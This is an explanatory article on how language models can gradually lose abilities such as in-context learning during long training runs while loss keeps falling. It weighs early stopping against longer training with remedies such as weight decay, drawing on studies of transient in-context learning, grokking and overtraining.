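# Gradual Capability Loss in Long Training Runs: Whether Developers Notice It and When to Stop Early

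## What developers watch during a training run, and what early stopping means

Gradual capability loss is the decline, within one training run, of something an AI model had already learned to do. It can happen while every routine measure of the run looks normal. Suppose a company is three weeks into training a language model, and the loss, its main measure of progress, is falling as planned. A copy of the model from the first week could read the definition of an invented word in its prompt and then use the word correctly nine times in ten, but this week's copy does so only seven times in ten. Unless the developers test for that skill, they will carry on without knowing they have a decision to make about the rest of the run.

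### Loss, checkpoints and benchmarks

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty would give zero. Training loss is the average of these numbers over the training text. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, write it in the standard form:

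L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎ ; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of tokens, and x₍<ᵢ₎ is all the tokens before xᵢ. Training adjusts the weights, one batch at a time, to lower this average.

Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text that developers keep out of training. If training loss falls while validation loss rises, the model is memorising its examples and getting worse at new ones. Large language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so their two losses tend to fall together.

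Loss does not measure whether a model can do algebra or follow an instruction. To test such abilities, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, and run benchmarks on them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run benchmarks far less often than they record the loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers logged validation loss continuously over 1.2 trillion tokens but ran their five benchmarks only every 50 billion tokens, or about 24 times. Validation loss fell quickly in the first half of training and then levelled off, while scores on the five benchmarks changed in different ways. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also reports tests of saved checkpoints, using a fixed suite that covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scores on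 knowledge and question answering generally rose, though at different rates and at different times.

One reason for the long gaps is the compute that evaluation requires. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) says the usual method, in which the model writes out full answers, takes too much compute to be practical during training. It proposes small add-on predictors that estimate a checkpoint's success rate from its internal activity. Another reason is that benchmark scores are noisy. For the trillion-parameter model in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), developers keep a benchmark for monitoring only if its scores are stable over training and rank models much as tests after post-training do.

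Developers who test regularly take a falling score seriously. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026, *Bielik 11B v3*) tracked Polish and English benchmarks while training a model for European languages. They ran the tests on separate machines to avoid slowing the run. In their experience, a decline usually points to a problem in the data and "seldom proves reversible".

A loss curve can also look fine when something is wrong from the start. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a case in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The logs were clean for two days, but at around one trillion tokens, checkpoint tests showed that the model was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising. The team traced the gap to a bug in how the software set the starting weights when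 it split the model across processors, and restarted the run. The model had not lost any ability, but the loss curve alone could not show that it was behind. The team noticed only because it had the older model's checkpoints for comparison.

### The stages of a run

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict general text, takes most of the time and money. Post-training then makes the model usable by fine-tuning it on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pre-training, including its later phases, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. At two dollars per processor-hour, the total was about $2.75 million.

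Developers usually lower the learning rate, which scales each weight update, late in pre-training. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens of a general mixture, then 2 trillion of a mixture with better code and mathematics, and then 1.1 trillion with added reasoning data while the learning rate decayed. This decay complicates stopping early, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not been through it. Developers can run a separate decay phase from the older checkpoint. Hugging Face did something similar for testing, running decay phases of 50 billion tokens on different data from a checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens.

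SmolLM3 is also an example of overtraining, which means training a model on more data than would give the lowest loss for the compute used, usually to get a small model that is cheap to run. Its 11 trillion training tokens come to about 3,700 per parameter. The rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla work is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute.

### Early stopping in its classical form

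Early stopping is older than language models. Prechelt's 1998 guide, *Early Stopping*, describes the textbook method. Developers split the data into a training set and a validation set, train only on the first, and measure the error on the second every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the last check, and keep the weights from that earlier check.

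Real validation error curves are too bumpy for a rule that stops training the first time the error rises. In one of Prechelt's examples, the error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the best stopping point was epoch 205. Stopping just after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would have given an error about 1.1% worse than at epoch 205, but in roughly a seventh of the time needed to reach epoch 400.

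The common remedy is a patience rule. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, define it as ending training when the chosen validation measure has failed to improve for a set number of consecutive epochs, then keeping the best checkpoint. With a patience of three and validation losses of 2.10, 2.05, 2.07, 2.06 and 2.08, training stops after the fifth epoch and the developer keeps the second checkpoint. More patience uses more compute. Across 1,296 training runs on small networks, Prechelt found that slower stopping rules improved results on new data by about 4% on average and took about four times as long.

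Deciding when to stop training is separate from deciding which checkpoint to keep, and Apicella and colleagues show that the difference affects which measure to use. They trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When they let every run finish and then picked a checkpoint, choosing by the measure they ultimately cared about, such as accuracy, often worked as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. When that measure also decided when training ended, it could do worse, and no measure was best in every case. The numbers from these small classification tasks do not carry over to language models, but the distinction does, because a developer who has saved checkpoints can finish the run and still release an earlier one.

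The classical recipe for early stopping is less justified for large models. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that their validation error can fall, rise and fall again, and concludes that early stopping is useful mostly on small datasets.

With the fading ability described at the start of this section, training loss is still falling, and often validation loss is too, so a patience rule based on either one never triggers. Developers need a separate test of the ability itself, which somebody must have thought to write. In this setting, early stopping means ending a run, or releasing an earlier checkpoint, because a measure other than training loss has peaked. Classical early stopping gives up a model that was getting worse on new data, but here the later model may be better at most things, so stopping early sacrifices those gains to keep one ability.

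### How an average can hide a decline

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on some ability, and during part of a training run the loss on those tokens rises by 0.2 while the loss on the others falls by 0.01.

| Tokens | Share of text | Change in their loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on the ability | 1% | +0.20 | +0.0020 |
| All others | 99% | −0.01 | −0.0099 |
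| Whole text | 100% | | −0.0079 |

The average loss falls by about 0.008, so the curve looks like progress. But a rise of 0.2 means that the model now gives the right token about 18% less probability than before wherever the ability matters. Had those tokens improved along with the rest, the average would have fallen by 0.010. The decline only makes the curve slightly less steep, and a developer would need a very exact forecast to notice. Validation loss does not help, since it is the same kind of average over the same kind of text.

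More generally, if the loss rises by r on a share p of tokens and falls by f on the rest, the average loss keeps falling as long as p·r is smaller than (1 − p)·f. With the figures above, the loss on the affected tokens could rise by almost 0.99 before the average stopped falling. The model would then be giving the right token little more than a third of its former probability.

In real training, overall loss can fall while loss on some tokens rises. Lin and colleagues took a language model with about a billion parameters, trained it further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and tracked its loss on some 320,000 validation tokens. Overall loss fell smoothly, but only 26% of tokens showed a notable fall. Loss stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. Some of those rises may have come from moving a general model onto mathematical text. They also don't show that the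 model lost an ability, because the tokens that got worse may not depend on any common skill.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, saw the same unevenness in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a single token typically sat on a plateau, dropped within a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted each token's history with an S-shaped step:

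ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))]

In this formula, a is the point reached in training, σ is the standard S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, τᵢ is the midpoint of the step, λᵢ sets how abrupt the step is, Δᵢ is its height, and ℓᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ is the level after it. A positive Δᵢ means the model learned the token. Wang and colleagues also allowed negative values of Δᵢ, so that the fit could capture tokens the model came to predict worse. After an early unsettled period, the average of these steps was the kind of smooth curve developers are used to seeing.

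### The claim and the opposing view

A model can also lose an ability without any token getting harder to predict, if it finds another way to reach the same answers. The argument for stopping early comes from a study of this kind of loss, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The study trained small models on sequences that could be solved either by in-context learning, which uses information in the prompt, or by in-weights learning, which recalls associations stored in the weights. In-context learning appeared first and later gave way to in-weights learning, while training loss fell. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers may not know an ability is fading, because it fades gradually. It may therefore be desirable to stop training some models before the compute budget runs out, even if training loss is still falling,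 but developers would have to establish this case by case.

The opposing view is that developers should go on training and treat the cause. Longer training still improves the model in other ways, and a decline may come from something they can correct, such as bad data or too little regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small. The two sides part on four questions:

1. Do abilities fade in real language models, in pre-training or in post-training, or mainly in small models on artificial data?
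2. Would developers notice a slow decline, given the tests they already run and how noisy the scores are?
3. Does stopping early make a model safer, or only less capable in some respects and more capable in others?
4. How could anyone choose the stopping point, when different abilities may peak at different times and some may never peak at all?

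## The case that abilities can fade unseen and some runs should stop early

The case for stopping some runs early rests on the 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which small models lost in-context learning while their training loss kept falling. Both could happen at once because of how the task was designed.

### A task with two solutions

The task uses Omniglot, a standard collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. Singh and colleagues took 1,600 characters and gave each one a fixed label. Each training example is a row of eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the model has to predict. Three of the eight drawings show the same character as the query, and another three show a single different character, so the model cannot succeed by repeating the most common label in the row.

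Suppose the query shows a character whose label is 23. The model can look for another drawing of that character in the row and copy the label beside it, which is in-context learning. But the character has the label 23 in every training example, so the model can also memorise the pairing and ignore the row, which is in-weights learning. Both strategies give 23, so developers cannot tell from training accuracy which one the model is using.

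Singh and colleagues therefore used two further tests. In the in-context test, each row shows four drawings of each of two characters, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1. Memorised labels do not help, so the model has to read the new ones from the row. The score counts only the choice between 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50%. The in-weights test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's character out of the row, so the model can answer only from memory. Guessing on this test succeeds about once in 1,600 tries.

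### Fifty million steps

The standard model was a 12-layer transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It trained for up to 50 million steps, on 32 rows at a time. Its score on the in-context test rose and then fell, while its score on the in-weights test rose slowly. It answered the training rows with 100% accuracy, and the loss kept falling. A second run from a different random starting point showed the same pattern.

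Stephanie Chan and colleagues had used the same setting in 2022 and found that it strongly favours in-context learning. Their runs ended at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and their curves showed no sign of a later decline. They saw in-context learning fade on other data, where some training rows lacked the query's character. That is less surprising, because the model can answer such rows only from memory. In the 2023 experiment, every row contained the information the model needed, so it never had to memorise.

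This was also not classical overfitting, because the model almost never saw the same row twice. It saw the same 32,000 drawings over and over, but there are more than 10²⁷ possible rows. Its training loss was therefore in effect a loss on new rows, and a validation set of similar rows would have shown the same healthy curve.

### Why the loss keeps falling

In strategy substitution, the model replaces one way of reaching the right answers with another and loses whatever only the old way could do. Here, it loses the ability to use a pairing it has never seen, such as a familiar character with a new label. The training task never requires that ability, so losing it doesn't raise the training loss. No training example gets harder, whereas some tokens did in the previous section's worked example.

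The exchange may even lower the loss slightly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in attention, the operation by which a transformer compares one position in its input with others and draws information from them. Attention turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. If one item matches the query and its score is higher by s than those of n other items, its weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

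With seven other items, the matching item gets a weight of about 0.955 if its lead is 5 and 0.9997 if its lead is 10. The weight never reaches one, so the wrong labels always affect the answer slightly. Memory may not have this limit. If copying from the row gave the right label a probability of 0.99 and memory gave it 0.999, the model would be right either way, but its loss would fall from 0.010 to 0.001. These figures are only an illustration, and in 2023 the explanation was a conjecture.

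### What delays the fade

Singh and colleagues varied the model and the data to see whether the decline was peculiar to one setting.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper model | No clear trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About as steep |
| Wider model | Higher | Gentler |
| More drawings of each character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Steeper |
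| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| Moderately skewed frequencies | Much later | Gentle |
| Extremely skewed frequencies | In-context learning never appears | None to measure |
| Moderate L2 regularization | Present | None within the run |

The number of characters matters more than the amount of data. Two datasets each had 256,000 drawings, one with 12,800 characters drawn 20 times each and the other with 1,600 characters drawn 160 times each. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with more characters, perhaps because the model was trained on each one less often and took longer to memorise its label.

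Skewed frequencies have a similar effect. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the item at rank x is proportional to x^(−α), so when α is 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Setting α to 1 greatly delayed the peak. With α at 2, a few characters made up so much of the data that the model memorised them and never learned to use the row.

Singh and colleagues thought that human language's large vocabulary and Zipfian distribution of words might explain why nobody had yet reported the fade in large language models. But both properties only postpone the decline, and overtraining makes runs longer. To make their experiment more like language, they also replaced the drawings with the numerical vectors that Meta's LLaMa models use for word pieces, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. In-context learning did not always appear on this data, but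 whenever it did, it later faded, and sooner than with images.

Width might have its effect because a wider model is better at in-context learning, or because it has room for both strategies. To test these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained models on rows that only context could solve and on rows that only memory could solve. Extra width consistently helped with the memory rows but not with the context rows. The researchers took this as evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network, and that a wider network reduces the competition.

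L2 regularization adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss. At moderate strengths, it kept in-context learning from declining for as long as the runs lasted, but the model learned little or nothing in its weights, and what it did learn there tended to fade. At strengths above 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again and in-weights learning never developed.

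A regularisation penalty on the attention layers alone did not stop in-context learning from declining. Penalising only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers, where other researchers had located stored facts, reduced the decline. Regularisation therefore seems to protect in-context learning by discouraging memorisation, which would explain why the model could not do both. The evidence in language models was indirect. DeepMind's Chinchilla work had found that weight decay improved results, but only late in training.

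### The argument for stopping early

Developers who overtrain a small model assume, though they rarely say so, that once the model has learned to use its prompt, it will keep doing so as long as the loss improves. The experiment is a counterexample. The decline was so slow that one checkpoint would look much like the next, and a shorter trial run would have ended before the decline was visible. Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline, so a developer could not count on a bigger model to avoid the problem.

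A useful language model needs stored knowledge, such as the capital of France, and in-context learning, so that it can follow a document in its prompt that contradicts what it has memorised. Regularization preserved in-context learning at the expense of stored knowledge, and unlimited training did the reverse. On moderately skewed data, however, a model partway through its run had some of each. Singh and colleagues concluded that, for such data, stopping at the right time was the only effective way to get both in one model. They could not give a general stopping point because the timing of the in-context learning peak varied with the data and the network's width.

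A developer who wants to stop at the peak has to measure it, and the result depends on the test. Singh and colleagues used a stricter test that swaps the labels of two familiar characters. If the model has learned 23 for the first and 24 for the second, the row shows 24 for the first and 23 for the second. The model answers correctly only if it uses the labels in the row instead of those it memorized. In a shorter run with 12,800 characters, the score on the stricter test had already begun to fall, while the ordinary in-context test showed no decline. A team using only the ordinary test would have trained past the point where the model began to favour memorized labels.

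Singh and colleagues acknowledged that developers typically tune their training settings using tasks that need in-context learning, so they are less likely to miss a complete collapse. The warning applies best to a partial decline, or to a decline in a kind of in-context learning that the usual tasks do not cover.

### How one strategy replaces the other

The 2023 experiment showed the exchange only in the model's behaviour. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in a model small enough to examine part by part. Apart from the layers that read and write tokens, the model had only two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head is a unit that moves information from one position in the input to another. The rows were also shorter, with two labelled drawings and a query.

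By the end of training, the model was using the row as a list of possible labels and its memory to choose among them. It did barely better than chance when the query's label was absent from the row, but picked the correct label 98.7% of the time when that label was present next to the wrong drawing. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, and we will call it the hybrid strategy.

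Both strategies run through the same two layers:

| | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at each label | Heads look at the drawing just before the label and attach information about it to the label | Heads look at the label itself |
| Layer 2, at the query | Heads find the label that carries a drawing like the query | Heads find the label that went with the query's character during training |
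| Output | Heads copy that label | Heads copy that label |

Singh and colleagues established this by swapping parts between checkpoints. They first gave every checkpoint the finished model's second layer. For checkpoints after the early part of training, this barely changed the test scores, so the second layer had hardly needed to change during the switch. They then put the input stage and first layer from one checkpoint into later checkpoints of the same run, which made those checkpoints behave much as the model had at the earlier one. The switch from one strategy to the other therefore happened in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one.

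The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though the model later drops it. On rows with random labels, which only in-context learning can solve, a new model got stuck and learned very slowly. It learned fast when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. In-context learning thus uses parts that the network is building for the hybrid strategy, and it is ready before that strategy is. The two strategies help each other in the second layer and compete in the first, hence "coopetition", a business term for cooperation between rivals.

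In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model only on rows that suit the hybrid strategy, then moved it to the standard rows, which allow both that strategy and in-context learning. In-context learning appeared for a while if they made the switch early, but not if they made it after the hybrid strategy had fully formed. In this small model, further ordinary training would not bring the ability back, so a developer who wanted it would need an older checkpoint.

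They condensed the account into a toy model, which in simplified notation has the loss

L = (M₁ + μ) · M₂ + α · C

M₁ measures how far the in-context mechanism is from complete, and M₂ does the same for the hybrid mechanism. C is large when the network maintains the separate parts of both at once, and α sets the weight of that penalty. μ is the small error that remains even when in-context learning is perfect. If μ is zero, completing either mechanism brings the product to zero, and the network permanently keeps the one it learns faster. If μ is above zero, only the hybrid mechanism can remove the remaining loss. In the simulation, the part specific to in-context learning had 20 numbers to learn and the part specific to the hybrid had 160. The network learned the in-context mechanism first and the hybrid more slowly, and the competition term then drove the in-context part back to zero.

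The toy model implies that in-context learning should last if it is made as accurate as its rival. In the standard rows, the query and its match are different drawings of the same character, so the match is never exact. Singh and colleagues replaced the matching drawing with a copy of the query. In-context learning then persisted, and the model still followed the row even when the labels were exchanged. This supports the 2023 conjecture about imperfect matching.

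They repeated the change in the 12-layer setting from 2023 and saw no downturn there either. That evidence is weaker, because the ability had not fully faded in the comparison run with ordinary data in the time available. Still, the result weakens the case for stopping early, because changing the data preserved an ability that had seemed to need an early stop or heavy regularization. It does not show that the model would keep its stored knowledge as well. The result may also be encouraging for language models, because text contains many exact matches. A name that recurs in a document, for example, is usually the same string of tokens each time.

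The fade does not depend on the two-layer circuit in the table, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never forms that circuit. The paper attributes the fade to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity, in which a more complicated memorised solution replaces a simple general rule because it fits the training data better.

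*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further and explains the fade in terms of underfitting. On this theory, a model trained on a limited set of tasks moves toward the memorised solution from the start. Partway through training, it has learned only the simpler components of that solution, which happen to approximate the general rule. Early stopping would then preserve the ability by leaving training unfinished, but the training loss would be higher.

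### Later tests in language models

Singh and colleagues did not test large language models in their 2023 work, which they called perhaps its most significant limitation. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later test in pre-training, in *Dual Process Learning*. They studied what they call structural in-context learning, the use of context to handle a word the model has stored nothing about. Someone who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective from their places in the sentence. To put a language model in the same situation, Anand and colleagues replaced the vectors that represent the two words with random numbers.

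The test used saved checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, a set of retrained copies of Google's BERT model. A simple classifier had to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal activity. On the random words, its accuracy rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. With real words in the wrong places, as in "the happy is dog", the model came to rely less on position and more on what it had stored about each word.

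Anand and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B, a text-generating model with public checkpoints. The model had to complete the syllogism "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are what?" With ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With a random vector in place of X, accuracy peaked early and then dropped below chance. The remedy from 2023 did not work for this form of the ability. In their small-scale experiments, increasing weight decay tenfold made almost no difference, but resetting the word vectors at intervals early in training preserved the ability.

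This confirms that something like the 2023 result can occur in models trained on real text, but those models lost a narrow ability. Few users will type a word the model never saw in training. In most of the small-scale runs by Anand and colleagues, models could still learn in context with familiar words after losing structural in-context learning.

Ordinary in-context learning also appears intact at the end of real training runs. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of random tokens, repeated its beginning, and checked whether they continued it correctly. Final Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more did so in 93% to 100% of cases, and four Llama models in at least 99.7%. Scores were lower with rare tokens. Near-perfect copying leaves little room for a hidden decline in that skill, but this test does not measure what a model does when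 its prompt conflicts with what it learned in training. Other scores do sometimes fall during pre-training. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) found declines on eight tasks, and *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reported at least one decline that later reversed. None of these studies shows a large language model acquiring ordinary in-context learning and then losing it as pre-training continues.

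Evidence from fine-tuning comes closer to showing strategy substitution. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a small experiment on Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it to memorise where certain people live, then stated in the prompt that a person lived somewhere else. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. This shows that new memories can override the prompt, but not that an ability fades in an ordinary run, because the training targeted those facts.

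Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found an ability that rose and then fell during ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts and counted how often the answer followed the passage. For Llama2-7B, that share rose from 30% to 60% early in fine-tuning, then fell to about 35%. Average scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading-comprehension test, kept improving. The same pattern appeared in two other model families and with two other fine-tuning datasets.

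The proposed explanation resembles the one for the small models. Some fine-tuning examples can be answered only from the supplied text, such as a question about which instrument an unknown person called Emmy played. Others, such as the same question about Einstein, can also be answered from memory. Early on, the examples about unknown people have the higher loss and push the model towards using the text. Once the model handles them well, most of the remaining improvement comes from the other examples, which push it back towards memory. Removing examples that made no use of a supplied text did not stop the decline. On one of the tests, reliance on the prompt peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, and a developer who chose the checkpoint with the best benchmark average would have picked one that had already lost much of that reliance.

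## The case for training longer and treating the cause of a decline

Developers who see a model losing an ability can stop the run, or they can keep training and change what is causing the decline. The first argument for continuing is that small models are cheap to use but need very long training to become good, so stopping early would mainly hurt the models that most people can afford to run.

### Why small models get so much training

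Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2N operations per token. The developer does the training computation once but has to run the model every time somebody uses it.

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, the run would have ended after 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the way through. The full run took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. With the same compute and a ratio of 20, Meta could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably have had a lower loss, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much compute for every token it processed or generated. After some 5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model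 would have saved as much compute as its training took.

Most developers now train far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models (models before post-training). Among ordinary dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The smallest models therefore get the longest training for their size, and in the 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues, in-context learning also declined most steeply in narrower models.

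Overtraining helps even more when users sample many answers to the same question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They fixed the compute for training and for answering, so smaller models got more attempts. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, a model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter scored 49.9%. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. The smaller model got about 27 attempts to the larger one's two, and extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. Overtrained models won on all eight tasks. They also won after fine-tuning on each of the three tasks used for it, although the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was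 then lower. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Longer training also keeps improving the average score. Huang and colleagues trained separate 271-million-parameter models on different amounts of text and tested each on 37 groups of tasks. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct answers.

| Training tokens per parameter, one pass | Average bits per byte |
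|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.910 |
| 25 | 0.868 |
| 50 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 0.802 |
| 200 | 0.778 |
| 350 | 0.765 |

Four passes over the largest dataset, a total of about 1,400 tokens per parameter, lowered the figure to 0.738. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites gains from training beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

These results suggest that keeping every run short would sacrifice substantial gains, but an average over 37 groups of tasks can improve even when performance on one of them declines. The gains also shrink as runs get longer. Going from 12.5 to 25 tokens per parameter lowered the figure by 4.6%, while going from 100 to 200 lowered it by 3.0%. Giving up the last part of a long run therefore sacrifices much less performance than giving up the same number of tokens near the start.

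### Gains that arrive late

Stopping early can also miss an improvement that has not yet begun. The best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new examples rises sharply much later, when its training accuracy is already perfect.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, reproduced this with a three-layer network and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, while accuracy on unseen digits was still low. Test accuracy then climbed to a peak at around a million steps. Stopping the run when the network first got every training image right would have left a network that had mostly memorised them.

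Epoch-wise double descent is a second case, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again during training. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found this in large image classifiers trained on data with some deliberately wrong labels. A patience rule would have stopped those runs during the rise and missed the second fall. But their medium-sized networks followed the classical curve, in which the error rises and stays up, so stopping early was right for those networks.

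Developers of language models may not need to give these cases much weight. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is of little practical concern. Researchers mostly see it on small algorithmic datasets, and it becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. To produce it on other kinds of data, they have typically had to start the network with much larger weights than usual, as Prakash and Martin did by multiplying theirs by eight. Jeffares and van der Schaar also note that suitable regularization is expected to remove the form of double descent that appears as networks get larger.

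A more modest version of the argument survives this criticism. Jeffares and van der Schaar point to studies in which models kept improving in other ways after ordinary validation performance had levelled off, including in robustness to inputs designed to fool them and in performance on kinds of data absent from training. Stopping early, like training for longer, may therefore sacrifice an ability that nobody was measuring.

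### Collapse after grokking

Prakash and Martin kept training their digit network to 10 million steps. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell to about 50%. They saw a similar decline in a small transformer that learned modular addition (finding the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number). Its test accuracy fell from an average of 97% at the peak to an average of 68% later. They call this "anti-grokking" and describe it as a return to chance, although both networks were still far better than chance.

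In the same digit experiment, then, training longer helped at 100,000 steps but hurt after a million. The experiment also supports treating the cause of the decline. The collapse occurred without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. When Prakash and Martin repeated the run with a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy slipped slightly after its peak and then held for a long time.

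They also looked for a warning sign that needs no test data. They randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and checked for eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, that were too large for a random matrix. The digit network had no such outliers at its peak but an average of 7.5 in its first layer by the end. The sign is imperfect, however, because the run with weight decay ended with two outliers in that layer even though its accuracy had barely fallen.

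Both the late rescue and the late collapse are hard to apply to pre-training. Training on 1,000 images, 200 per step, for 10 million steps means two million passes over the data, far more than in pre-training. Huang and colleagues repeated their data up to four times, and validation loss was still falling at every model size, even with the least data.

### Stronger weight decay can make a better starting point

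If the recipe causes a decline, a shorter run merely limits the damage. Weight decay is one of the settings a developer could change instead. In AdamW, the usual training algorithm, each step first adjusts a weight θ in the ordinary way and then shrinks it:

θ_new = θ_adjusted − γ · λ · θ

Here γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting, which often defaults to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0004, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.004% per step when λ is 0.1 and by 0.04% when λ is 1.0.

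Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether weight decay affects plasticity, their term for how well a model learns during later fine-tuning. They pre-trained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and an OLMo-2 model in the 1-billion class, all on 20 tokens per parameter, and a further set of OLMo-2 models on 140. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 10 for the two smaller Llama models and from 0 to 1.0 for the others. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six that required written reasoning, five on language and common sense, and one on refusing harmful requests.

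Models with more than the default weight decay generally did better after fine-tuning, unless the setting was high enough to spoil pre-training. At 20 tokens per parameter, all four models had their best average on the reasoning tasks with a setting of 1.0. For three of them, validation loss after pre-training was lowest at a smaller setting, 0.5 or 0.6.

The clearest conflict between the two stages came from the OLMo-2 models with 140 tokens per parameter:

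| Weight decay | Validation loss after pre-training | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | Worse than with 0.3 or 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | Best |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | Better than with 0.1 |

The model with a setting of 1.0 typically gave the right next token about 9% less probability than the default model did, and it scored five points lower on general benchmarks. After fine-tuning, it still did better on the reasoning tasks. A developer who chose by loss, or even by benchmark scores before fine-tuning, would have picked the worse model for reasoning.

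Higher weight decay again gave better results when Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with three pre-training learning rates and, separately, with 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings on two of the tasks. It also made information in the models easier for a simple classifier to read out, simplified some of the attention matrices, and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Any of these changes might explain the benefit, but the evidence that they do is only correlational.

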